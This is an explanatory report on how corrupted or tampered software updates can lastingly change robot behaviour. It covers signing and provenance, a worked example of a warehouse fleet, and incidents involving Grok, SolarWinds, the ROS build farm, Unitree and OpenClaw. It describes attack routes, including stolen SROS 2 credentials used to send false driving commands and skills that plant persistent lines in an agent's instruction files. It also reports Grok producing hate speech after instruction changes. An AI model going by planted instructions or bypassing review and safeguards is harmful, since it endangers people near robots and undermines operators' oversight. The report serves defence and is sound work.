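# Corrupted software updates that lastingly change a robot's behaviour: causes, detection and safeguards

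## What a robot update contains and how it can go wrong

An update is any new code, settings, model weights or data that a publisher sends to a robot already in use. Robots in places such as warehouses and hospitals receive updates throughout their working lives, usually over a network and often with nobody nearby. Most updates repair faults or add abilities. An update can also change how a robot moves and reacts in ways its owner never asked for, and some of those changes remain after the code that caused them is gone. The fleet's operator then has to work out what changed, where the change came from and how to restore the old behaviour.

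Corrupted updates are an old problem on ordinary computers, but they are more dangerous on robots. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Federated Trust for Embodied Robot Capability Marketplaces* that operators roll back a bad installation on a server, whereas a bad installation on a robot can damage property and hurt people. There is little public evidence from working robots, though. In *SoK*, a review of 89 studies on the security of humanoid robots, Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2025) catalogued 39 kinds of attack but knew of no major, publicly documented attack on a humanoid. Much of their catalogue comes from researchers' demonstrations, many of them on industrial arms, cars or drones.

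### The layers an update can replace

A robot's software is a stack of programs and data from different makers, and an update may replace any part of it. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) describes a teardown of the Unitree G1, a humanoid already in production, and lists what ran on it. Mayoral-Vilches works for a robot-security firm and so has some interest in finding weaknesses, but the inventory is mostly plain description.

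The boot firmware is the lowest layer. It runs first when the power comes on and starts everything above it. Designers tend to exclude at least a minimal part of it from updates, because a failed update there puts the whole device at risk. Boot firmware that accepts new images needs some check on their origin. Surve and colleagues describe a demonstration on the FlexPendant, the handheld panel of an industrial robot. The panel accepted an unsigned boot image, the altered firmware survived restarts, and the researchers used it to show the operator a false robot state.

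The G1's operating system is Ubuntu, a common version of Linux, with a core adapted to respond within tight time limits. In one experiment that Surve and colleagues cite, programs competing for the processor caused delays of only microseconds, but these were enough to make a research humanoid miss its deadlines. Its balance loop, which ran 1,000 times a second, failed and the robot fell over. An operating-system update could in principle cause the same failure without changing any motion code.

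Middleware passes messages between the robot's parts, for example camera images to the program that plans a route. The usual choice is ROS 2, the second generation of the Robot Operating System. Despite its name, ROS is a collection of tools, libraries and conventions, not a traditional operating system, according to the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026). The G1 that Mayoral-Vilches examined still ran a ROS 2 release from June 2020 whose support had ended in May 2023.

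Control code turns goals into motor commands. On the G1, this layer includes a main motion controller, a program that estimates the robot's position and posture, and separate services for the arms. Mayoral-Vilches counted 22 services in all, and one master program starts them in a fixed order.

Much of what a robot does depends on settings such as joint limits, top speeds and the force at which a gripper lets go. These are easy to overlook because they look harmless. Surve and colleagues report an experiment in which researchers altered the controller parameters of an ABB industrial arm, without changing the program itself, and the arm became less accurate and less stable. Robots that plan with language models also take written instructions, such as a text describing when and how to use a skill. *Agent Skill Security* (2026), a survey of such skill packages for AI agents in general, finds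 that the usual supply-chain checks can confirm that a package is intact but cannot determine how a language model will interpret the text inside it.

Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine its outputs. In a vision-language-action model, they turn camera images and a spoken or written instruction into robot movements. An engineer can read a changed line of control code and judge it, but nobody can do that with a few billion changed weights. A backdoor (behaviour planted in a model that appears only when a chosen trigger is present) is therefore very hard to spot by inspection.

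Stored state, finally, is what the robot records in use and relies on later, such as maps, calibration values and memory files. Unlike the other layers, it is largely written by the robot itself. An update can overwrite stored state directly, or change it indirectly by making the robot record different values from then on. Those values may remain after someone reinstalls the old code.

A single download can change several layers of a robot's software. Moran (2021), in *IoT Firmware Update Architecture*, an Internet Engineering Task Force document on updating small connected devices, notes that one image may contain code, configuration data and even an entire file system. It may also contain only the differences from the previous version. Developers may intend to update only the gripper, but somebody still has to check the contents of the file to confirm that nothing else changes.

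### The path from a developer's change to the robot

Suppose a developer edits the routine that slows a robot down near people. A colleague reviews and approves the change, and the source repository (the shared store of the program's code) records both names. A build platform then fetches the approved code and its dependencies (packages written by other people) and turns them into a package that the robot can run. For weights, the corresponding step is a training run, whose inputs include the training data.

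The source code that a reviewer approves and the package that leaves the build platform are different objects. This difference is the main concern of SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry specification for protecting software on its way from source to user. Code can change after a scan or review, at any stage from source through build and packaging to distribution. A weakness at one stage leaves the user unsure whether the code that runs is the code that somebody checked.

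The publisher next signs the package and a manifest, which lists the update's files with their digests and version numbers. In the architecture Moran describes, the update's author has no permission to upload to the download server or to start an update. The author hands the files to the operator of the devices, sometimes through a longer chain of companies, and the party with authority over the devices decides whether to deploy the update.

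A small program on the robot checks for new versions at intervals or receives a notice when one is available. It checks that the manifest's signer is authorised to update this device and that any other components the update needs are present, then downloads and installs the files. Usually the device then restarts, and the bootloader or a similar trusted program checks the new software again before running it. On the G1, the update services start in the first group, before motion control, and Mayoral-Vilches saw one of them keep a persistent connection to an outside server.

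Moran lists nine decisions a device must make before applying an update. They include whether to trust the author, whether the file is corrupted, whether the update fits the device and whether it is older than the installed version. The rest concern timing, format and storage. None concerns how the device will behave afterwards, so a robot could make all nine correctly and still install an update that causes it to drive into shelves.

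### Digest, signature and provenance

A hypothetical settings file with one character is enough to show the basic checks. The character is the digit 1, which sets a robot's top speed at one metre per second.

A digest is a short value computed from a file that changes if the file changes. With SHA-256, a widely used method, the digest of a file containing only the character 1 begins 6b86b273. Replacing the 1 with a 2 produces a digest that begins d4735e3a and has no visible resemblance to the first. A file of several gigabytes has a digest of the same length. A robot that already holds the right digest can detect any alteration, whether an attacker or a bad network connection caused it.

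The robot needs a trustworthy way to get the right digest, because an attacker who can swap the file can perhaps swap the digest too. A digital signature solves this problem. The publisher uses a secret key to make a signature from the digest, and the robot checks the signature with a matching public key. The public key doesn't need to be secret because it cannot produce signatures. *Digital Signatures*, a page by the US standards institute NIST, says a signature gives assurance that the claimed signer signed the data and that nobody modified it afterwards. *Why Software Signing (Still) Matters* (2025) describes this as a direct connection between a file's integrity and its publisher's identity. A signature can also serve as evidence to outsiders, since the publisher cannot easily disown it later.

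Suppose the publisher's own engineer typed 2 by mistake. The publisher computes the digest of the wrong file, signs the digest and sends out the update. Every check on the robot succeeds, and the robot drives at twice the intended speed. The signature proves that the publisher approved these exact bytes, but it can't show whether the approval was wise or whether the person who gave it had looked at the file.

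Provenance, the checkable record of who made a piece of software, from which sources and by which build steps, helps with that part. For the one-character file, the record might show which engineer made the change, who reviewed it (or that no one did), which version of the source was used and which server packaged it. SLSA compares a list of a program's components to a food ingredient label, which is believable because of the rules for handling the food along the way. A provenance failure occurs when an update contains something whose origin the publisher cannot account for, even if the content turns out to be harmless.

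### An invented fleet, and what counts as drift

In this invented example, a company runs 400 warehouse robots for 10 hours a day each, a total of 4,000 operating hours daily. On software version 4.1, the robots make 2 protective stops per 100 operating hours. A protective stop is an automatic halt when a robot detects or predicts contact with something. The company then installs update 4.2, which has a valid signature but contains a module that nobody at the publisher can account for. After the installation, the rate rises to 3 stops per 100 hours.

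Across the fleet, that means 120 stops a day instead of 80. Somebody watching one robot would hardly notice, because it went from stopping once every 50 hours of work to once every 33 or so, or roughly from every fifth day to every third or fourth.

Behavioural drift is a lasting change in how a robot acts in the same situations, compared with an earlier version. If the warehouse took on extra staff in the week of the update, the robots would stop more often because they met more people, which would not be drift. Drift is not a fault in itself. Moran points out that publishers issue some updates specifically to make a device behave differently where it already works. Drift is a problem when nobody intended the change, or when the people responsible for the fleet never approved it.

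A change is persistent if it survives a restart, further training of the model, or removal of the code that introduced it. A change may survive one of these and not another, so the term "persistent" is vague unless the writer says what the change survived. The false display on the industrial robot's panel survived restarts. In the invented fleet, a harder test would be to reinstall version 4.1 and see whether the rate returns to 2. If it stayed at 3 under otherwise equal conditions, the cause would have to be in something the reinstallation did not replace, perhaps calibration values that the robots recorded while running 4.2.

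A change is systemic if every robot on the version shows it in the same situation. To check this, the company needs figures for each robot, because a fleet average can hide differences between them. An average of 3 stops per 100 hours could mean that all 400 robots now stop 3 times. It could also mean that 360 robots stayed at 2 and the other 40 jumped to 12, perhaps because those 40 have sensors from the same worn batch or work in the same badly lit aisle.

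### Three causes behind one symptom

SLSA mentions that code can change after a check unintentionally, through insider threats, or through compromised accounts. A fleet operator can usefully sort bad updates by intention and by whether they followed procedure. Deliberate tampering means that someone altered the update to do harm or gain control, either from outside with a stolen account or from inside. An unreviewed insider change comes from someone with legitimate access who bypassed review, quite possibly with good intentions and under deadline pressure. An honest fault is an unintended error in an update that went through every required step.

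Checks on the robot are poor at telling these three apart, because all of them can arrive with a genuine signature. Tampered code can have one if it was altered before signing or if the attacker could use the signing key. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that their installation check cannot stop an insider who holds a valid trusted key and uploads malicious code. They leave that case to code review, careful handling of keys and records of the build.

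The robot's behaviour often doesn't reveal the cause of a fault either. Surve and colleagues list two flaws that can both leave a robot acting on out-of-date sensor readings. One is an ordinary programming fault in ROS 2 that, under certain timing, could let a receiving program take a message before the sender had finished writing it, and so work with old or partial data. The other is a weakness in the security layer of DDS, the messaging standard that ROS 2 commonly uses, which would let an attacker record genuine messages and send them again later. Someone watching the robot wobble or brake late couldn't tell which flaw was responsible.

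The rise from 2 to 3 among the 400 robots also has several possible explanations. An attacker may have planted code that delays the distance readings. An engineer may have lowered the threshold for expected contact after a near miss and skipped the review, in which case the extra stops might even make the warehouse safer. Or a routine change to the camera driver may be delaying images slightly. The unexplained module may also have nothing to do with the rise, which could come from another, fully documented part of 4.2. The provenance failure and the drift are separate findings. They arrived in the same update, which is a reason to suspect a connection but far from proof.

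Going back to 4.1 is a sensible first step whatever the cause, but what the company should do next depends heavily on the cause. If the fault was accidental, a corrected 4.3 may be enough. If someone tampered with the update, the attacker may still have access to the build platform, so the company would have no more reason to trust 4.3 than 4.2.

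## Finding the points where unknown code can enter

In the invented fleet, update 4.2 contains a module that nobody at the publisher can account for. Before the company can trust another update, it has to work out where that module could have entered. It could have come through the publisher's own staff, packages written by outsiders, the build system, the signing key and the server that distributes packages, the updater on the robot, or direct access to the robot that bypasses the update path.

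There is a documented case for each, but only three of the six are real incidents. Someone changed the instructions of the chatbot Grok in 2025, and intruders got into SolarWinds and the ROS build farm. The other three are demonstrations by researchers. None of the six is a known case of a malicious update changing how working robots behave. Grok and SolarWinds have nothing to do with robots, but they are still relevant because robot makers build software and write instructions for their models in much the same way.

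### A change that skips review

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, runs Grok, which answers questions on the social network X. Grok's answers depend partly on a system prompt, a standing text of instructions that the model receives along with every question. At about 3:15 in the morning, Pacific time, on 14 May 2025, someone changed that text. For several hours that day Grok brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about a baseball player's salary or the renaming of a streaming service.

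xAI's statement, which appears in full in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, called the change unauthorised. According to the company, the new text directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and whoever added it had circumvented the existing review process for prompt changes. xAI promised to publish its prompts, to have a team monitor Grok around the clock, and to add checks so that employees could not change the prompt without review. The last promise implies that until then they could.

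Almost everything confirmed about the case comes from that statement. xAI did not name the person, show the altered text or explain how the change got past review. Grok gave one user what was supposedly the new wording, but Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* cautions against believing a chatbot's account of itself. Platformer also describes an earlier prompt change, in February 2025, that briefly stopped Grok from naming Musk or Donald Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation. xAI reversed that change and blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI.

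Grok seemed to work normally again the next day, but soon afterwards it questioned the historical consensus on the Holocaust death toll. According to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), xAI had not clarified whether this answer was related to the change of 14 May. After a publisher admits to one unreviewed change, it is hard to tell where the effects end, because any odd answer from around that date could be a result of it.

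A robot that plans with a language model reads instructions of the same kind. If all 400 warehouse robots fetch their instructions from one server, somebody could add a sentence telling them to treat floor markings as advisory, and every robot would have it within minutes. The code and weights would be unchanged, so an engineer checking only those would find nothing. People noticed the Grok change quickly because the answers were absurd and thousands of people could read them. Robots that pass slightly closer to people would attract far less attention.

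### A package from somebody else

The outside packages in a robot's software often arrive already compiled, which makes them hard to read. In *Supply Chain Exploitation of Secure ROS 2 Systems*, Sakib, Martinez and colleagues (2025) tested what one malicious package could do to a robot with the available protections switched on.

Those protections are SROS 2, the security tools for ROS 2. When SROS 2 is on, each program on the robot holds credentials (certificates, secret keys and permission files) and ignores messages from any sender without them. An operator creates the credentials with a tool that comes in a package. The researchers altered that tool so that it also sent the attacker a copy of any credentials it created, but otherwise worked exactly as before.

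The test vehicle was a Quanser QCar2, a small self-driving research car, on a route with four stop signs. The hypothetical attacker was a third-party distributor whose version of the security package had replaced the official one, and who had no physical access to the car or administrator rights on it. When the researchers connected the attacker's machine to the car's network with the stolen credentials, it could detect all the protected message channels, and the car's programs accepted its messages as genuine. Without the credentials, it could detect none of the channels.

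The researchers then sent five kinds of false message while the car drove its route:

- A false command to stop halted the car on a clear path.
- A false command for full throttle ended in a high-speed crash.
- False steering values made it turn abruptly and leave its path.
- A false report of a stop sign 0.6 metres away made it stop too early.
- A false report that the sign was 5 metres away made it drive on when it was already close to a real one.

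Sakib and colleagues describe one trial of each kind and give no success rates, so their study shows that the attack can work but gives little evidence of how reliably it does. It also makes two assumptions that favour the attacker. The malicious package is already installed at the start, so the experiment doesn't measure how likely a robotics team is to install one. The attacker's receiving machine was on the same private network as the car, because the car had no general internet connection. Somebody who had only published a package would still need a way into that network.

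The car's own driving program never changed in this experiment. The false messages came from outside, so the car would presumably drive normally once they stopped. Stolen credentials are a longer-lasting problem. Even if the team replaced the bad package with the official one, the attacker's copies of the credentials would still work until the team issued new ones to every program.

Sakib and colleagues recommend checking a package's digest against a trusted registry, using secure build systems and making signing compulsory. They also suggest that each program should check whether the values it receives are physically plausible. Such checks would stop some attacks, but perhaps not the ones they ran with stop signs, because 0.6 metres and 5 metres are both ordinary distances for a stop sign and would pass a simple range check. The program would need to detect that the sign had jumped from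 one place to another, or compare the message with the camera image.

### The build system

An intruder who controls the build platform can alter the package while the approved source stays clean.

The best-known example is the attack on SolarWinds, whose Orion software many large organisations used to monitor their networks. Attackers got into the company's build environment and added their own code to Orion as the build system was assembling it. SolarWinds signed the result with its genuine key and, from about March 2020, sent it out as a routine update. The security company FireEye discovered the code that December, after finding intruders in its own network. The US government later attributed the operation to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

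Checking the signature did not help customers, because the signature was genuine, and reading the source code in the company's repository would not have helped either. Building the same source again on a separate machine and comparing the results could have exposed the tampering. This works only if two clean builds normally come out identical, which takes some effort to arrange.

SolarWinds estimated that fewer than 18,000 customers had installed an affected version. The attackers went further with only a small fraction of them, about 100 companies and nine federal agencies by the White House's count in February 2021. An attacker might similarly send the same altered update to 400 robots but exploit it on only three, and the fleet average would then look normal.

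Sakib and colleagues cite SolarWinds and the 2024 backdoor in the compression package XZ Utils as evidence that malicious code can go undetected in trusted software for some time.

### The signing key and the package server

The closest robotics equivalent to the SolarWinds attack is a break-in at the ROS build farm, the machines that compiled and signed packages for the Robot Operating System. Many robots and research labs installed their software from there.

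The operators of the ROS build farm announced on the project's forum that an intruder had gained enough control to reach the private key that signed the packages and to put new packages on the public server (gerkey, *Security issue on ROS build farm*). They believed the intruder got in through a flaw in a plugin for Jenkins, the program that automated their builds. They had no reason to think that anyone had used the key or planted a package, but they could not yet rule it out.

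The operators' posts date the repairs to the first week of June 2019 and describe the break-in as recent. Sakib and colleagues also date the break-in to 2019, though some accounts give 2018. The posts don't give the day the intruder first got in.

A few days into the investigation, the operators and outside experts had found no sign of anything beyond a common type of attack by a group that wanted free computing power. Even so, the operators thought they were "unlikely to ever be able to completely rule out malicious interference" with the packages. Their caution makes sense, because an intruder could have reached the signing key, so valid signatures could not prove that the packages were unaltered. To check, the operators would need an independent record of what each package should contain.

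The operators set up a new build farm with a new key and rebuilt every package for the four ROS releases they were keeping on the main server. They moved the packages for older releases to a separate server without rebuilding them, signed the package lists there with that server's own key, and told users to assess the risk for themselves. Anyone running a robot on one of those older releases therefore had packages that were covered by a valid signature but dated from before the clean-up.

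ROS 2 was a milder case because its packages came from a different server, although they shared the signing key. In Open Robotics' *Key rotation for ROS 2 apt repositories*, the maintainers said they believed the ROS 2 packages were intact, so they replaced the key and left the packages unchanged. This was probably reasonable, but it relied on their unproven judgement that nobody had misused the key.

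Users also had to add the new key and remove the old one by hand on each machine, and update any software images they had built. Removing the old key was easy to forget because leaving it in place broke nothing. If nobody removed it, the robot would keep trusting a key that an intruder may have copied. After such an incident, it helps a fleet operator to know which robots still trust the old key and which installed packages date from before the rebuild.

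### The robot's own updater

The robot's updater is supposed to reject files that did not come from the publisher. In February 2026 the group Austin Hackers Anonymous (AHA!) published a flaw that Andreas Makris had found in the update files of Unitree, which makes the G1 humanoid and the Go2 robot dog. It is listed as CVE-2026-1442 in the public catalogue of security flaws.

Unitree encrypts its firmware packages, and the robot accepts any correctly encrypted package as genuine. According to AHA!'s *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), outsiders can obtain the key material for these packages. Someone who has it can decrypt a package, change its contents and re-encrypt it, and the robot will accept the result. A digital signature would prevent this, because the robot would hold only the public key, which can be used to check a signature but not to create one.

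According to AHA!, someone could replace the robot's entire operating system, which would let them ruin the robot permanently, add hidden functions, or install a backdoor that survives later updates. Such a backdoor could make a change in behaviour last, because an operator who noticed something wrong might not fix it by installing the next official version.

At the time of publication, however, there was no publicly documented method for getting altered firmware into the update process without the owner's knowledge. The severity score of 7.8 out of 10 is also based on the attacker having local access and a user taking some action. In MITRE's catalogue entry, *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), the US cybersecurity agency CISA judged that the flaw had a working demonstration and total technical impact, but that attackers could not exploit it automatically. The flaw is therefore serious if an attacker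 is with the robot, but there is no obvious way to exploit it from far away.

NIST repeats the caveat in its database, and there seems to have been no public report since of such a method or of a fix for this flaw. AHA! did not try to notify Unitree, citing the company's past hostility to reports of flaws, so its advisory contains no reply from the manufacturer. The group believed that the flaw affected all of Unitree's products at the time. NIST's list includes several versions of the Go1 and Go2 robot dogs.

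An older Unitree updater had a simpler weakness. NIST's *CVE-2025-45467 Detail* reports that the updater in Go1 firmware, up to a version from May 2022, checks a new file only against a checksum computed with MD5, an old method. This detects a corrupted download, but an attacker can get past it by replacing the checksum along with the file.

### Direct access to the robot

An attacker who can take control of a robot doesn't need to send it an update. On 27 August 2026 the security researcher Olivier Laflamme published two flaws in the G1 EDU, a version of Unitree's humanoid. Either one gave him root, meaning full administrator control, on the computer that runs the robot's motors, camera and speaker. According to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026), he could use one flaw from a network that reached the robot and the other from within Bluetooth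 range, without pairing with the robot first.

Laflamme reproduced the flaws on four robots, according to *Баги в роботах Unitree G1 EDU позволяют получить root-права* (2026), a report in the Russian computer-security magazine Хакер. He also showed that one compromised G1 could attack another without his help. He tried this on only two robots in one room, so nobody knows whether the attack would spread through a warehouse with dozens of robots.

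Laflamme lists the affected firmware as versions 1.4.5 to 1.5.2. *CVE-2026-76640* (2026), the entry for the Bluetooth flaw from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, covers all versions up to 1.5.2. Operators should probably assume that robots running older firmware are vulnerable too.

Paganini (2026), in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*, quotes Laflamme's list of what an attacker might do with this control, which includes replacing the robot's onboard AI models or planting a backdoor in them, tampering with how it perceives and moves, and disabling collision detection on a machine that weighs about 90 pounds (40 kilograms). Neither Paganini nor The Hacker News describes a test of any of these, but they are plausible because an administrator can normally replace any file on a computer.

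Such a change would not show up in the update history. The robot could still report version 4.1 while running altered weights, and an engineer comparing version numbers across the fleet would see nothing unusual. The pattern of affected robots might reveal it. If 40 of the 400 warehouse robots suddenly stopped far more often, and all 40 charged overnight in the same room, direct access would deserve a closer look than the update all 400 share.

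Unitree has fixed part of the problem. The Bluetooth attack originally relied on the company's cloud service, which would give any logged-in customer the key to someone else's robot. In July 2026 Unitree added an ownership check, which stopped the attack as Laflamme first performed it. An attacker would now need the account linked to the robot or a key obtained earlier. The faults in the robot's own software took longer to fix, and at the end of August The Hacker News could not confirm any fixed version. Modern Robotics' *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (December 2026) reports that Unitree released firmware 1.5.5.0 on 1 September and that this version blocks the attack, although Laflamme had not checked this himself.

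The cloud service is easy to overlook as an entry point because it is nowhere near the robot. In the abstract of a 2025 talk at Germany's Chaos Computer Club (CCC), another team claimed that a flaw in Unitree's cloud management had let them take over any G1 connected to the internet. They also got full control of a robot by feeding its AI agent instructions it should have ignored. Modern Robotics describes a comparable fault in Shark robot vacuums, where someone with the certificate from one machine could command others in the same cloud region. The researcher tested this on two vacuums of his own. The manufacturer, SharkNinja, fixed the fault on its side, so owners did not need to act.

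In December 2026, the Robotic Hacking Community, a group with links to the DEF CON hacker conference, launched a public database that gives some idea of how common such openings are. Modern Robotics reports that attackers could use 167 of its 255 robot-specific flaws over a network, without a login or any action by the user. Only 127 of the 255, about half, had confirmed evidence of a fix, compared with 90 per cent of flaws in AI software. The counts cover only disclosed flaws and partly reflect which robots researchers chose to examine. They don't measure how often anyone attacks a robot.

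Until a fix is available, owners can make the robot harder for attackers to reach. In response to an earlier flaw that also allowed takeovers, Mayoral-Vilches advised owners of Unitree robots to connect them only to isolated Wi-Fi networks and to disable Bluetooth (IEEE RAS, *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*).

### Narrowing down the entry point

The company with the unexplained module can rule out several of these routes by comparing copies. Its engineers should first check the package that the publisher signed. If the module is on the robots but not in that package, it came in through the updater or through direct access. If the signed package contains the module, the engineers should compare the package with a fresh build of the approved source, made on a separate machine. If the module is missing from the fresh build, that points to the build system, or to someone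 who had the signing key and replaced the package afterwards. If the module is in both, it was already in the source or in an outside package, and the review records should show whether anyone approved it.

This comparison only works if the publisher kept the original package and can build the same source twice with the same result. It also has to include written instructions and weights, since a change like the one to Grok would not alter any program files.

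| Entry point | Who could use it | Check that would catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Change without review | An employee with permission to edit code, settings or a model's instructions, or someone using that employee's account | A release system that refuses any change without a second person's recorded approval |
| Third-party package | A distributor who offers an altered copy, or someone who controls the original package | For an altered copy, comparing its digest with the official one; for a bad original, reviewing the package and its provenance |
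| Build system | An intruder or insider with access to the build servers | Building the same source on a separate machine and comparing the two packages |
| Signing key and package server | Anyone who obtains the key and can publish on the server | Comparing published packages with an independent record of what the build produced; the robot's signature check would pass |
| The robot's own updater | Someone with access to the robot, or with a way into the update process | A digital signature that the robot verifies before installing |
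| Direct access | Someone on the robot's network or within Bluetooth range, or with control of its cloud account | Regularly comparing the files on the robot with the approved manifest, using a method that an intruder with full control can't falsify |

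## Working out which changes outlast the code that made them

Suppose the company traces the unexplained module in update 4.2 to an outside package and removes it. Whether the robots return to 2 protective stops per 100 hours depends on what the module did. If it only delayed the sensor readings, the extra stops should end once it is removed. If it also altered a settings file, the robots' maps or a model's weights, those changes will remain.

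An update can change behaviour through code, settings and instructions, stored state, or weights, listed roughly from easiest to hardest to undo. But all four are easy to undo if the company has a clean copy of what changed and knows it needs to restore it.

### Code in the sensing or control path

If the module delays each distance reading by 50 milliseconds, a robot driving at 1 metre per second brakes 5 centimetres late and makes more protective stops. Once the engineers remove the module and restart the robot, the readings arrive on time and the robot brakes normally on its first trip. The engineers can confirm the cause by putting the module back on a single test robot and checking that it brakes late again.

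Removing the code sometimes fails because it has already installed other code. Some clear examples come from OpenClaw, a program that runs on a person's computer and lets a language model read their email, run commands and change files. Users extend OpenClaw with downloadable skills, and although it is not robot software, a robot that plans with a language model can take the same kind of add-on.

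Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research group, describes malicious skills from early 2026 that posed as automatic updaters and registered a scheduled job on the computer. The job kept the attacker's connection going after the owner had deleted the skill. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection (Part II)* (2026) describes a weather skill whose suggested test command displayed the weather but also added the attacker's login key to the computer's list of accepted keys. The key still works after the owner deletes the skill, though only if the attacker can reach the computer over a network and its login service is running. VirusTotal calls the skill a proof of concept.

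A module on a robot could leave a job or a key behind in the same way, so the engineers need to look for everything that appeared on the robot after the update, including files the update didn't contain.

### Settings and instructions

Installers often leave existing settings files alone so that owners don't lose their adjustments. If update 4.2 raised the top speed in such a file from 1.0 to 1.2 metres per second, a robot could go back to version 4.1 and still drive at 1.2. It would then be running old code with new settings, a combination that perhaps nobody had tested.

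New code can also bring back old settings. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's account of a case in July 2025, two months after the unreviewed change to Grok's instructions. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI updated code upstream of the chatbot, and the update unexpectedly added instructions the company had stopped using to the ones Grok was meant to receive. The next day Grok praised Hitler, posted antisemitic replies and called itself "MechaHitler", in some cases when nobody had asked for anything of the sort. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI temporarily disabled the chatbot.

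xAI's engineers could read the revived instructions, but they still had to run experiments to find out which lines were responsible. They settled on three. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Another told it to understand the tone of a post and reflect that tone in its reply, and the third asked it to reply like a human and keep things engaging. A reviewer might well have approved the last two. According to xAI, the lines led Grok to go along with whatever was already in a thread, including hate speech.

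An instruction for a robot could be just as misleading. "Match the pace of the people around you", which sounds considerate, would make warehouse robots speed up when staff are running to meet a deadline.

xAI said that the cause was independent of the underlying language model, in a statement that appears in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* also reports that the company blamed the system prompt and not the model. If that is right, Grok's weights were the same before, during and after the incident.

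This is the company's own account, and Elon Musk complicated it in a post on 12 July. He wrote that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level" (quoted in Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI Apologizes for Grok's Antisemitic Rants That Praised Hitler*). He seems to have meant Grok's political leanings in general, not only those 16 hours. Both statements could be true. The old lines may have set off the episode, while the model's training determined what it wrote once it was instructed to match the mood of a thread. In that case, deleting the lines ended the episode but left a model that some other line could push in the same direction.

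xAI removed the old code, reorganised the system and published the new prompt. By its own account this was an honest fault, unlike the change in May, but to users the two would have looked much alike.

### Maps and other records the robot keeps

Stored state is harder to restore because each robot has its own. The publisher can send the same settings file to all 400 robots, but it has no master copy of the map that robot 217 has built over a year in one warehouse.

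In late January 2021, iRobot released firmware 3.12.8 for its Roomba robot vacuums, which map the rooms they clean. Griffin (2021) reports in *Robot vacuums go out of control after software update* that owners of the i7 and s9 models then complained that their machines spun in circles, hit furniture, left the charging dock at odd angles and could not find their way back to it. The update had installed automatically, so some owners may not have known about it. iRobot began returning affected robots to the earlier software and said that a corrected update would take several weeks.

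Rolling back to the earlier software apparently didn't help some owners. Dunhill (2021), in *Latest Roomba Update Has Created "Drunk", Spinning Robots*, quotes one whose Roomba still spun around, drove in strange patterns and left the dock diagonally. It also went back to recharge five times, for a total of eight minutes, on a job it had previously done on a single charge. Other owners had no trouble with the new firmware.

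These are user reports from Reddit, and neither Griffin nor Dunhill gives a cause. The update may have damaged the stored maps, which the old software then kept using. An owner could have tested this by deleting the map and letting the robot make a new one. The update may also have left behind a wrong value for the battery's charge, which would fit the strange recharging. Alternatively, the battery may have been old, or the rollback may have failed on that machine. There is slightly better evidence that the update affected stored state in some way, because many owners told Dunhill's sources that their preset cleaning programs had vanished. Reinstalling the old firmware would not restore a deleted program.

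In the Roomba case, a routine update changed how working robots moved and, if the owners were right, rolling it back did not fully undo the change. Nobody seems to have suspected tampering.

### How a map can carry an error forward

The 50-millisecond delay in the invented fleet can show how a robot might keep behaving wrongly even with the right code. By the time a distance reading arrives, the robot has driven 5 centimetres since taking the measurement. It adds the measured distance to its current position, so it calculates that the shelf at the end of the aisle is 5 centimetres farther away than it is. In this example, the aisle is one-way, so the error always points in the same direction, and the robot gets its true position from markers on the floor.

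Each night the robot moves the shelf's position on its map 20% of the way towards the position it observed that day. Updating gradually is sensible because a single bad reading can't do much damage.

The map is correct when update 4.2 arrives. On the first night the shelf moves by 20% of 5 centimetres, which is 1 centimetre. That leaves a gap of 4 centimetres between the map and the biased observations, so the shelf moves by another 0.8 on the second night, for a total error of 1.8. Every night leaves 80% of the gap, so after k nights the gap is 5 × 0.8^k and the error in the map is

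5(1 − 0.8^k) centimetres.

After ten nights the error is about 4.5 centimetres.

The company then removes the module. From the next morning the observations are correct and the robot brakes on time, but the shelf is still 4.5 centimetres out of place on the map. Each nightly update now removes 20% of the remaining error. About 1.5 centimetres remains after five nights, and the error takes 18 nights to fall below a millimetre.

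An engineer who checks the maps on the morning after the rollback will find the whole error still there and may wrongly conclude that 4.2 didn't cause it. One who checks two weeks later will find an error of only about 2 millimetres and may mistakenly credit whatever repair the company tried last. The error will also differ between robots that now run the same code. A robot that spent those ten nights in the repair shop has no error, while one that received 4.2 only three nights before the rollback has an error of 2.4 centimetres.

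The map recovers only because of the floor markers. Many robots have no such markers and work out where they are by matching what they see against the map. If every shelf on the map is 4.5 centimetres too far down the aisle, the robot's estimate of its own position will be off by the same amount in the same direction. When it adds a correctly measured distance to this wrong position, it gets the shelf position already on the map. The nightly update therefore has nothing to correct, and the error need not shrink. To remove it, somebody has to supply an outside reference, such as a charging dock at a known position, or restore a map from before the update.

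### Memory files

Robots that plan with a language model may also keep notes in ordinary sentences, for example that the staff at packing station 3 want deliveries on the left. An OpenClaw agent keeps what it has learned in a file called MEMORY.md. Other files, including SOUL.md and AGENTS.md, describe its character and the rules it should follow. OpenClaw gives all of these files to the language model at the start of every session, and the agent can rewrite them as it works.

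VirusTotal found a published skill, devinism, whose installer adds lines to SOUL.md and AGENTS.md. The language model then receives those lines every time the agent runs, and they may remain after the owner deletes the skill's folder. A virus scanner would find no suspicious program, because the only lasting effect is on the agent's behaviour. In its own description, the skill is "the first AI religion" and a harmless demonstration of how ideas spread between agents, so it is not clearly malicious. A malicious skill could use the same method to add a line such as "always run commands without asking".

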